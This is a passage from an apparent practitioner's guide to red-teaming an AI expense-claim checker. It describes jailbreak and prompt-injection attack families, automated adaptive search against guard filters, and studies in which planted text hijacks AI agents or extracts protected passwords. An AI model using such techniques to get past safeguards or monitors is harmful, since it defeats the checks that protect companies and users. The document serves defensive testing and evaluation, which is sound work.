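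Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, judged 94.4% of cases correctly when acceptable content stayed acceptable, but only 38.0% when a new rule forbade it. The best version of SingGuard judged 57.0% of the newly forbidden cases correctly. These tests involved no attacks, so a company that tightens a rule should expect more false passes even when claimants are honest.

The tester can add cases to the bank with little work by changing a rule and reusing the existing claims. For example, if the tester lowers the threshold in Rule 5 from $75 to $50, a $60 dinner with only a card slip goes from compliant to non-compliant. Only the reference answers need to be rewritten.

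### Choosing the attack variants

In February 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a method for organising tests of single-message jailbreaks. MLCommons argues that when organisations rely on informal collections of attacks, they end up testing different things and cannot justify their coverage to an auditor. The method starts with a taxonomy that classifies attacks by how they manipulate the model instead of by what they achieve. Each attack belongs to exactly one of the narrowest categories. Testers then write several variants per category and document how they selected them.

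MLCommons presents this as groundwork, not a benchmark, and reports no scores, so it's hard to tell how much a taxonomy improves a test. But a taxonomy is useful for the expense checker because it shows what the case bank omits. The attack families described earlier follow the same principle.

Putting each attack in exactly one category gets awkward when attacks combine several techniques. Timm and colleagues built their whole test out of combinations. They collected 67 techniques and sorted them by the role each plays in an attack:

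| Role | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request and can work alone |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds supporting material around the request |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text or converts it to another medium |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed further message after the chatbot's first answer |

Each variant combines a core strategy with any set of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. An attacker can include or leave out each of the 21 augmentations, so there are 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) possible sets before any other choice. This is why 67 techniques are enough to produce more than 100 million valid variants.

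Nobody can test all the attack variants, so how they are sampled matters. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced tester specified another 500 by hand. Both groups covered the 23 core strategies about evenly, so neither was mostly refinements of one successful strategy. An even spread helps find weaknesses, but it doesn't reflect how often real attackers use each strategy.

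The tester can also use these roles to label attacks on the expense checker that combine techniques. Each case would count once, under the technique that does most to hide the violation, with any others listed in a separate field. A violation with a Hungarian receipt and two pages of irrelevant travel notes would count as disguise, with distraction listed beside it. Most of the 480 cases should use a single technique, because when a combination succeeds, the tester can't tell which part of it worked. Combinations are closer to what a determined claimant would try, so the tester could write a few dozen more and report them separately.

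For the expense checker, a standard set of eight variants might contain three disguises (rewording, a foreign-language receipt and a poor photograph), one split, two texts that address the checker, and two distractions. The tester should write new wording for each variant, even when the technique is old. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted published techniques instead of copying them, because developers tend to patch the exact wording of well-known attacks. Their variants were all fixed in advance, as are the cases in a bank, so neither can replace an adaptive test.

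### Checking the altered cases

Every altered case then goes back to the adjudicators, who judge it blind. If an altered violation now complies, or an altered twin now breaks a rule, the tester repairs or discards it.

This step catches more than careless editing. If the tester photographs the itemised receipt in the Rule 5 twin so badly that nobody can read the items, the employee no longer has a usable itemised receipt. The twin has become a violation, and a checker that blocks it is correct. Translation can also weaken an example's harmful meaning or change the right answer, so SingGuard rechecked each translated example under the same policy and dropped those that no longer matched.

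Two adjudicators who each judge 1,080 cases make 2,160 judgements, which take 72 hours at two minutes each. A language model can save some of this time by discarding drafts that are obviously broken. It shouldn't decide the reference answers, because it may misread the same claims that the checker misreads, and the bank would then record the checker's mistakes as correct verdicts.

Near-duplicates waste the adjudicators' time and make the bank look bigger than it is. Two dinners that differ only in the name of the restaurant are one seed. Text-similarity software will find such pairs, but it will also flag every violation and its twin, which are similar on purpose. So the tester should compare seeds only with other seeds.

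Similarity software can also miss cases that look different but share the same flaw. Mazza and Levi found this in a set of 112 research plans that were supposed to violate instructions in various ways. All 112 had the same fault, a missing tag at the end, so a checker that looked only for the tag would have scored perfectly. Mazza and Levi restored the tag, set 30 plans aside as training examples and kept the other 82 as compliant cases. A person then introduced different faults into those plans to make 82 violations. For expenses, the tester can ask adjudicators to write down the fact that makes each seed a violation. If they write "wine, no client" for all five Rule 8 seeds, the tester should change at least two to involve beer at a staff party or a cocktail on a hotel bill.

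### Records and empty cells

For each case, the tester should record the rule it breaks, the attack family, the seed it came from, its source, the date and the policy version. For a twin, the rule to record is the one that the matching violation breaks.

The source matters because cases written by people and by AI can differ in difficulty. Mazza and Levi tested ten models on four tasks, each with a set of human-labelled cases and a set of AI-written cases that a person had verified. On the privacy and health tasks, all ten models scored higher on the AI-written cases. GPT-4.1, for example, got 97% right on the AI-written privacy cases and 82% on the human-labelled ones. On the research plans, however, it got 58% on the AI-written cases and 80% on the human-labelled ones. The direction of the difference isn't predictable, and a tester who replaces human-written seeds with AI-written ones could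 change the score even if the checker stays the same.

With these records, the tester can count the attacked violations for each rule and family. The table shows how the finished bank might look. A dash means the family can't apply to the rule, and a zero means nobody has written a valid case yet.

| Rule | Disguise | Splitting | Addressing the checker | Distraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
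| 1. Filing within 60 days | 20 | – | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 2. Business purpose | 20 | – | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 3. Hotel limit per night | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 4. Economy class on short flights | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 5. Itemised receipt above $75 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 6. No expense claimed twice | 20 | – | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 7. Meal limit per person | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 8. Alcohol only with a named client | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
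| 9. No fines | 20 | – | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 10. Gift limit per recipient | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 11. No travel for family members | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 12. Standard mileage rate | 30 | – | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| **Total** | **220** | **30** | **120** | **110** | **480** |

Planted triggers have no column because they are meant to cause false blocks, while the threat model covers an employee who wants a false pass. They would need a separate bank.

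Every rule has 40 attacked violations in total, but the empty cells show that some rules aren't tested against every kind of attack. The dash for Rule 2 is harmless, because splitting a purposeless expense in two leaves two purposeless expenses, and the tester has used an extra disguise instead. The zero for Rule 4 is a real gap. An employee could file an economy ticket in one claim and the upgrade to business class in another, and testing with this bank wouldn't show whether the checker detects the split. Rule 12 has a zero because mileage claims rarely have attachments, and nobody has written one that does.

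Only 30 of the 480 cases test splitting. If all 30 got past the checker and every other attack failed, the overall attack success rate would be about 6%, which looks reassuring. The tester should publish the coverage table with the result so readers can see how little some cells contribute to the overall rate. Most of the filled cells contain only five or ten cases, which is enough to reveal a common failure but not to rule out a rare one.

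The same breakdown by category also helps with ordinary errors. In POLY-GUARD, Kang and colleagues found that the guards they tested had an average F1 score of 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation on the same social network. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of blocks that were justified, and a perfect score is 1. An average over all categories would hide this difference.

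### Splitting the bank

A developer who sees the cases can fix the checker's errors on them without improving it on other cases. The tester therefore divides the bank into three sets. Developers may read the development set and adjust the checker against it. The held-out set is for comparing versions of the checker, and developers see only the overall scores. The private set stays closed until a major release or an outside audit.

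The cases have to be divided by seed, because if one version of the Rule 8 dinner is in the development set and another is in the private set, the developers have in effect seen both. With five seeds per rule, two can go to the development set, two to the held-out set and one to the private set. The sets contain 192, 192 and 96 attacked violations, and each set has as many controls as attacked violations. One private seed per rule is enough for an overall figure but not for a figure per rule. All 480 attacked violations can count in the first test of a checker that nobody has adjusted yet.

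Testers also have to measure attacks on different goals from the ones they used to select them. Timm and colleagues screened their variants on 8 goals per subject area, then on 24 different ones, so a variant couldn't pass both rounds on the same goals. They then tested the remaining variants on all 72 goals in the area. Those 72 appear to include the 32 used in screening, so the final scores may slightly overstate how well the attacks work.

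The held-out set gradually becomes a less reliable test as developers use it to choose between versions of the checker, even if nobody outside the testing team reads it. If they try thirty versions and keep the one with the best held-out score, part of that score is luck. A much lower score on the private set would suggest that this has happened.

### Were the new prompts unseen or just harder?

A gap between familiar and new cases can have other causes, though, and one result shows how hard they are to separate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. The best guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones.

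Young suggests that the guards may have seen the public prompts in training (contamination), but accepts that the data can't prove it. The new prompts may instead have been harder. Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall of 57 percentage points, because the margin of error with 145 prompts is about 8 points either way.

The make-up of the two groups explains part of the pattern. A guard should block 135 of the 145 new prompts, or 93%. The public group includes about 500 ordinary, harmless chats, which most guards correctly allow. This raises public scores, especially for guards that allow nearly everything. Llama Guard 3 8B may have done no worse on the new prompts, even though its score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Young's separate figures for harmful prompts imply that it caught about 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones.

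By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. These figures are approximate, partly because the study's counts by source add up to 1,545 instead of 1,445, but they are precise enough to show that the harmless chats don't explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

The new prompts also differ in style from many public ones, which ask openly for something harmful. Young wrote the new prompts around professional pretexts, emotional appeals and similar framings, and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. Some of the expected verdicts are also doubtful. In one example, a customer asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. The request may break a shop's returns policy, but a guard that screens for dangerous content and was not given that policy should not be expected to block it. The annotators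 agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, but they may have been applying a standard that the guards were never given.

Contamination alone is also unlikely to explain the results on public prompts. The ten guards together got 57% of one collection of real jailbreaks wrong, although the prompts were public and dated from 2022 and 2023. However, Qwen3Guard did much better than the average, and its developers may have trained it on some of these prompts.

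Harder prompts and doubtful labels probably account for much of the fall. Contamination may have added to it, but Young's study can't show how much. A better test would use new prompts that match the style of the public ones and that people had judged equally difficult before any guard was tested on them.

The company can avoid the problem by writing all its seeds in one batch and assigning them to the three sets at random within each rule. The sets should then be about equally hard, so a large gap in results would suggest tuning or a leak. If the tester wrote the private set after learning which attacks worked, the company would face the same ambiguity as Young.

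A checker's score on new cases, split into false passes and false blocks, is a more useful basis for the company's choice than the gap between its scores on public and new prompts. A small gap doesn't show that a checker is accurate, because one that guessed at random would have no gap on average. Young recommends generalisation as the main measure and finds the smallest gap in Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which was right on 56.2% of public prompts and 49.7% of new ones.

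### Who may see the bank

The bank lists ways to get money out of the company, and everyone who works on it also files expense claims and could use them. The most sensitive part is the record of which attacks succeeded, so the tester should store it separately from the cases. Adjudicators need to read the cases, which they can receive in batches, but they never need the checker's verdicts. Developers get the development set, and managers get the coverage table and the scores. The tester should encrypt the held-out and private sets, log who opens them, and remove names and card numbers from any seed based on a real claim.

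Researchers differ on how much to publish. Kang and colleagues released their dataset, which lets anyone repeat their tests but also lets developers train on it. Young described the attacks in general terms, gave some examples and withheld the detailed templates. Timm and colleagues published a redacted report and offer the full version on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers of leading models and established security researchers. Applicants must give their name, organisation and intended use.

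MLCommons wants outsiders to be able to verify and regenerate test cases, which conflicts with keeping them secret. The company could publish its taxonomy, its procedure and a few development cases, and let an auditor run the private cases on the premises. An outsider could then build a comparable case bank without seeing the original.

Before publication, Timm and colleagues also sent the full report to the companies whose models they had tested. This helps developers fix weaknesses quickly. But after a fix, the same variants mainly show whether the developer has dealt with them, so a fair retest needs new ones.

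### Retiring cases

A case has leaked once anyone who can adjust the checker, or who might use the case to cheat, has had a chance to read it. Publishing a case leaks it, and so does emailing it to the checker's vendor. An ordinary test run might also leak it if the checker uses another company's model, because that company receives a copy of every claim. The tester should find out before the first run whether that company stores inputs or trains on them.

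When one version of a seed leaks, the tester should retire the seed, its twin and all their variants from the held-out or private set, since a reader who has seen one can guess the others. Retired cases can move to the development set, where the tester can use them to check whether a new version of the checker has brought back an old error. If the policy changes, the tester needs new reference answers for the affected rule, but the claims may still be usable.

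Replacing leaked seeds is easiest if the tester wrote spares in the original batch and kept them unused. Seeds written a year later may be harder or easier than the originals. To check, the tester can run both sets on an archived version of the checker that predates the leak. If that version does much worse on the new seeds, they are probably harder, and a fall in the current checker's score would be weak evidence that the checker has got worse.

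## Running the test with fixed cases, automated search and human testers

A finished case bank is quick to run, but it contains only the attacks that the tester thought of in advance. To find others, the tester can use automated search, in which a program keeps revising a claim in response to the checker's verdicts, or ask people to attack the checker by hand. Suppose that a verdict costs two cents and an hour of a person's time costs $40. A full test of the expense checker might then look like this:

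| Mode | Amount of testing | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cases | 1,080 cases, five submissions each | $108 | Which rules and attack families cause errors, and how often compliant claims get blocked |
| Automated search | 20 goals, up to 800 submissions each | Up to $320 | Whether a persistent attacker can get past the checker |
| Human testers | Five people, sixty hours each | $12,000 | Whether there are attacks that the bank and the search both missed |

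The search figure leaves out the cost of generating the altered claims, and none of the figures includes the adjudicators' time. Human testers still cost far more than the rest of the test, so they should come last. If the bank of fixed cases shows that the checker can't read Hungarian receipts, the company can fix that before it pays testers $40 an hour to find the same problem.

During development, the company should fix what each mode finds before moving on to the next. For the final measurement, all three modes have to run on the same version of the checker so that their results apply to the same system.

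### Fixed cases

Before running the fixed cases, the tester freezes the model, the policy and the settings. The tester submits each case to the checker five times, because the threat model allows an employee five submissions per expense, and should log the checker's full output as well as the verdict. The fixed cases cover all twelve rules equally, and the tester can repeat the run exactly on the next version. This mode is also the best of the three for measuring false blocks, because the search program and the human testers both look for false passes.

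A bank of 1,080 cases is small enough to run in full. Timm and colleagues had 1,500 attack variants and 360 goals, and testing every combination would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so they used the three rounds of screening described earlier. A variant passed each of the first two rounds if it succeeded on at least half of that round's goals in a subject area. Timm and colleagues called it universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in the last round. The first round, with 8 goals per area, took only 60,000 attempts per model. It also removes few strong variants, because one with a true success rate of 75% would fail it less than 3% of the time, assuming that its results on different goals are independent.

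The table shows how many variants were universal in at least one of the five subject areas in July 2026.

| Model | Of 1,000 random variants | Of 500 expert-built variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues call the first column "random search", but none of the variants changed in response to a model's answers, so both columns come from static tests. The expert's variants did much better. On Grok 4.5, 77% were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. But both sets had their highest success rates in much the same places, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas. The expert seems to have exploited known weak points more effectively, rather than finding new ones. A random bank can therefore show where a checker is weak, though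 it may badly understate the weakness.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but they note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stall. The test is therefore least informative about the models that did best in it. Newer models may change the ranking, and FAR.AI promises to keep it current in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

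The company shouldn't use the funnel's thresholds to test its expense checker. They suit a search for reusable attacks, but an employee trying to expense one bottle of wine needs only one claim to pass. So a variant that works on a single seed is worth keeping, at least as a starting point for the next mode.

### Automated search

Nasr and colleagues describe search as a four-step loop in which a program proposes altered cases, scores how close each one came to success, selects the most promising and updates its approach.

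Nasr and colleagues (October 2025; USENIX Security 2026) used this loop to break most of the twelve defences mentioned earlier. Two of the twelve change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off part of the input with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these two defences, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and search more than 95%.

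These rates depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against prompt sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these figures too, but they didn't test this.

Training a model on known attacks didn't help much either. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set, but search raised it to 96%.

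#### Filters

Four of the twelve defences are filters, which label a text safe or unsafe. They are the closest to a rule-checker. In the tests, they guarded an AI agent that handled tasks such as email and travel bookings, and the attacker planted text to make the agent do something its user hadn't asked for. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro except where noted in the table.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Search succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) | Ordinary tasks completed |
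|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard barely reduced either the agent's usefulness or its vulnerability to attack. The rates for Protect AI aren't quite comparable with the others, because the researchers excluded some goals that this filter accidentally made impossible.

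An expense checker should be easier to beat than these filters in one respect, because a dishonest claim only has to pass, while the planted text had to get past the filter and then take control of the agent. But the test was harder on the filters in another respect, because the search program received each filter's confidence score, which a claimant never sees. At least three of the four filters are also small classifiers that don't read a policy, so their results are weak evidence about a large model that reads the twelve rules and reasons about them.

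#### One attempt against fifteen

A test set presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives better evidence about large models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another, and copies of themselves, in 21 scenarios. In one, the attacker tries to get an AI auditor to score a particular vendor at least 70. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw every response, while the defender started afresh each round.

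In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (The abstract by Jain and colleagues on the conference website gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

An attacker with fifteen attempts would probably succeed more often than an attacker with one, even if it learned nothing along the way. To measure the effect of learning, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts or the responses to them. It succeeded in none of 36 battles, while an attacker that could see them succeeded in 13 of 36. In these scenarios, the attacker's success depended almost entirely on having that history.

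The size of the increase may not be typical, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios in advance so that attacks could succeed gradually, which favours a persistent attacker. Persistence also doesn't help against every model. When Cisco tested 15 models, spreading attacks over several turns raised success rates by more than 54 percentage points for two models but lowered them for three Amazon models. This is another reason to keep the fixed cases.

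The overall rates also don't show that Opus and Gemini have opposite weaknesses. In a larger follow-up on two scenarios, attackers got Opus to reveal a protected password in 30 of 60 battles, compared with 3 of 60 for Gemini. When the task was to judge a research paper and the attacker forged an instruction from someone in authority, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 battles and against Opus in none. The forged instruction is closer to what an expense checker would face, so a company that chose a model by its overall rate might choose the wrong one.

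#### Searching within the stated budget

The threat model for the expense checker allows five submissions per expense. In every combination of defence and model that Nasr and colleagues tested on the agent, the median successful automated search took at least 13 attempts. A limit of five would have stopped at least half of the successful searches.

But employees can practise on a public chatbot as often as they like, so the program should do the same. It can run the loop on a stand-in model given the twelve rules, and save the five real submissions for the attacks that work best there. How well this works depends on the models. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks, the attacks worked 67% of the time on their original target and 12% of the time on the other two models. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed on Gemini worked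 on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. The tester should therefore practise on several stand-ins, including at least one that is hard to attack.

Using more than one model as the attacker may also help. Jain and colleagues' three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But the three were run in three times as many battles, so a single attacker given that many might have done as well.

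In the separate strong-attacker test, the program also has the checker's instructions. Such information raised the success rate of search against a defence called MELON from 76% to 95%.

#### When the program cheats

A search program often gets a high score against a rule-checker by making the claim comply, because that is the easiest way to pass. If the program can rewrite the whole claim, it will soon produce claims for dinners without wine, which the checker correctly passes. A careless tester will record many of these honest claims as successful attacks.

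Nasr and colleagues had a similar problem in one test, where the program could choose both the phrase the model was supposed to produce and the text around it. The program learned to repeat the phrase many times. This scored well because language models tend to continue a repetition, but it didn't test the defence. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand.

In an expense claim, the tester can lock the facts that make it a violation, such as the wine on the receipt, and let the program change only the rest. Adjudicators still have to judge every altered claim that passes the checker.

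### Human testers

Search programs can miss attacks. Jain and colleagues point out that a model used as an attacker can find only the attacks it can write, and that such models sometimes refuse to write them. Human testers don't have this limit, and they may know things about the company that no program has been given, such as which restaurants print unclear receipts.

Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They also ran automated search against the same defences in 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

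This comparison favours the human testers, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the program had one run. Individual testers did less well than the group. Only three attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. A company that hires one or two testers can't assume they will do better than a program costing a few hundred dollars.

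The competition also shows why the tester should count goals achieved rather than successful submissions. With one Gemini model, 9% of submissions succeeded when the agent had no filter and 24% succeeded when it had PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. Participants earned more for shorter attacks, so many probably kept resubmitting shortened versions of attacks that already worked.

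#### The Constitutional Classifiers++ trial

Anthropic's January 2026 system went through a much longer human test. Testers could earn up to $35,000 for finding one attack that would get detailed answers to eight target questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports an estimated 1,736 hours of testing and about 198,000 attempts.

The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Finding it took 30 hours. No attack got all eight questions answered at that level of detail. The system's 0.05% refusal rate on real traffic matters just as much, because a system that refused everything would have passed the human test.

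The result is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the previous version. Testers had found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the previous version in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found one or two in 198,000 attempts, so the one they found in the new version is about what we would expect if nothing had improved.

A time-limited human test can overstate security. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal attacks on the earlier version that its official test had missed. The developers reply that finding these attacks took substantial effort and automated tools, and that human testing has to be repeated regularly anyway.

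#### Recruiting and briefing the testers

Anthropic gave its testers old target questions with the grading criteria, and found that this improved their submissions. It counted attempts only from people whose queries the system refused more than 5% of the time, because some participants may have wanted free access to the model more than the reward.

For the expense checker, the tester could recruit three employees who file a lot of claims and two outside specialists. All five should get the twelve rules and some solved cases from the development set. The employees should know only what the threat model allows. One specialist can then take part in the strong-attacker test, since Nasr and colleagues recommend that human attackers learn the details of every defence in the system. Payment should depend partly on the sums they get past the checker, so that they don't spend their time on trivial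 claims. Their submissions must go to a copy of the system that can't pay out.

### When to stop

The tester should write the stopping rule before the test begins. Otherwise, it is tempting to stop when the result looks good and continue when it doesn't.

Testing with the fixed bank ends when every case has been submitted five times. The search program stops working on a goal when adjudicators confirm a success or the budget for that goal runs out. Human testers stop when their allotted hours run out. When they succeed on one goal, they should move to the next, because one success doesn't show how many kinds of expense are vulnerable.

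If testers stop when one method finds nothing new, they can miss attacks that another method would find. Most of Nasr and colleagues' automated searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the permitted 800 attempts. Yet people succeeded in every scenario that both they and the program attempted, including those where the program had failed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, by contrast, the success rate was still rising when the attackers reached the 15-round limit, which the researchers had set to save computing power.

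Time limits for people have the same problem. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's latest system took 30 hours to find, so a test that gave each person 25 hours might well have missed it. With an earlier version, the only attack that got answers to all eight questions took 100 hours. The sixty hours in the expense checker's threat model come from an estimate of what cheating is worth to an employee. That is a better basis for a limit than how long the tester is willing to run the test. The tester should also record when each success occurred. If three of the five people got their first claim through in the last ten hours, a longer test would probably have found more.

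The company has good reason to end a test early if the fixed bank shows that a third of the attacked violations pass, because it already knows that the checker isn't ready and can save the $12,000. Another good reason is an attack that works on the live system, which the tester should report to the company at once rather than in the final report.

### Testing again after a fix

Testing a fix requires replaying the attacks that worked before, several times each. Jain and colleagues' attacks failed in a third of replays on their original targets, even though nobody had fixed anything. If an attack works two times in three, a single failure after the fix could easily be luck, but three failures in a row would happen by luck only about 4% of the time. The tester should also replay each attack several times before the fix to find out how reliable it is.

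Then the whole bank has to run again, including the compliant twins, because a fix that blocks every Hungarian receipt will still pass the replay test.

Finally, the program and preferably some people should attack the new version from scratch with the same budget as before. Jain and colleagues did this after adding a paragraph that told the defender to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. The paragraph worked very well where attackers had forged authority. In the scenario about judging a research paper, successes fell from 13 of 45 to none. But in the scenario about the protected password they stayed at 18 of 45, so a company that tested only the forged instructions would have wrongly thought the paragraph had solved its problem.

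A new version can also be better in one area and worse in others. Ten of the expert-built attack variants that Timm and colleagues tried were universal for biological threats on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal attacks as Grok 4.3, or more. Because Grok 4.5 is a different model and not a repaired Grok 4.3, these results are little evidence about any particular fix. They still show why the tester should retest the rules that nobody meant to change.

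### The checker alone and inside the full system

All of these tests can be run on the checker alone, with the tester giving it a claim and reading the verdict. In use, the checker depends on other software to transcribe the receipt, load the policy, enforce the five-submission limit and release the money. Any of these steps can fail. The transcription might drop the third page, or the payment software might treat a timeout as a pass. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that such bugs can be as effective as a deliberate attack, and recommends testing the whole system.

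The software around a model can greatly affect how well it resists attack, even when that software has no bugs. Jain and colleagues ran an open competition in which defenders all used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, but wrote their own software to build the prompts, manage the memory and read the output. Attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defenders, a difference that a test of the model alone would have missed.

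One such design choice is whether the checker can see earlier attempts. In three of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 battles when the defender started afresh each round, and in 17 of 54 when it could see the earlier rounds. Similarly, an expense checker that can see four blocked versions of a claim might be more likely to block the fifth. It might also wrongly block honest employees who are correcting mistakes, so the tester would have to submit some honest corrections too.

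Testing only the full system isn't enough either, because it can hide a weak checker. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, switching the model behind the PromptGuard filter from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5 Mini reduced the attack success rate from 94% to 75%. GPT-5 Mini's rate was also 75% without the filter. Someone who saw only the full-system results might credit the filter with a reduction that came from the model.

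The tester should run the same cases on the checker alone and on the full system, then compare the results case by case. If the checker alone blocks a claim but the full system pays it, the fault is probably in the connections between the parts. If the checker passes a violation but the system doesn't pay, some other control caught it, and the company should find out which one before anyone removes that control to save money.

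It isn't safe to work out the security of the full system from tests of its parts. Suppose that the company adds a second checker, and that each checker misses 10% of attacked violations. The share that gets past both is

Pr(both miss) = Pr(first misses) × Pr(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the claims they should catch. Together they miss 1% (0.10 × 0.10) if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same claims, in which case the second checker adds nothing. An adaptive attacker looks for claims that both miss, which is why Nasr and colleagues could still get past several filters combined. The search program therefore has to be run against both checkers together.

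An employee can't avoid the company's random audit of paid claims by rewording a claim, however, because the audit selects claims regardless of their content.

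## Computing the results: attempts, grader errors, intervals and cost

The tester submits each of the bank's 480 attacked violations five times, making 2,400 submissions. Suppose 24 submissions pass, and they belong to 12 cases from three of the 60 seeds. The tester could report an attack success rate of 1% (24 of 2,400), 2.5% (12 of 480) or 5% (3 of 60).

All three figures are correct, but they estimate different things. The 1% estimates the chance that a single submission passes. The 2.5% estimates the chance that an attacked claim passes at least once in five submissions, which is how the threat model defines success. The 5% estimates how often at least one of eight variants works on an expense when each is tried five times. That takes forty submissions, but the employee has only five.

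Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a rate measures before computing it. They found that published papers often leave the definition ambiguous and omit the calculation from their code. A reader usually can't recompute the rate unless the tester logged every attempt.

### Counting attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

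1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01, this is 5% for five attempts, 39% for fifty and 98% for 392.

The last number comes from a published comparison. Yangsibo Huang and others proposed an attack that leaves a harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly a chatbot chooses its words. They collected 392 answers to each request, had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and reported an 89% success rate on a Llama 2 model. A rival attack reached 31%, but it got only one answer per request. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, these figures can't show which attack is better. The rival altered each request 500 times to reach its final version, so a fairer test would have submitted 392 of those versions as well.

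Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the new attack at different settings. Single answers succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the answers became more random. Randomness made success less likely for many requests, but for others it raised the chance from practically zero to a few per cent, which becomes a large chance over 49 attempts. The same effect helps explain how plain requests, repeated 50 times, reached 83% on a smaller Llama 2 model.

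The formula holds for one case with a fixed p, but it can mislead when applied to an average. In the expense example, 1% of submissions pass, so the formula predicts that 4.9% of cases will pass at least once in five submissions. The actual figure is 2.5%, because the passes are concentrated in 12 cases that pass repeatedly. An adaptive attacker may do better than the formula predicts. The tester should measure success at the number of attempts in the threat model instead of extrapolating from one attempt.

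The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) compared an attack that wraps a request in fiction with one that keeps rephrasing it. The fiction attack got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while the rephrasing attack could collect up to 25 answers and succeeded on 64%. When both could collect five, the fiction attack rose to 66% and the rephrasing attack fell to 16%. The change also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Still, publishing results at several answer limits would let readers see such a reversal.

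### Variation between attack settings

Many attacks have settings of their own, such as the template or the number of rounds, and researchers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (May 2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to publish beside it. The Variant Sensitivity Measure compares the best setting with the average one:

VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate.

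It is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of goals on which at least one setting succeeds. The table shows some of their results for two attack families, each tested on 100 harmful requests. PAIR uses a second model to refine the request over several rounds, and bijection learning teaches the target model a code.

| Attack and target model | Settings | Best rate | Mean rate | VSM | Union Coverage |
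|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

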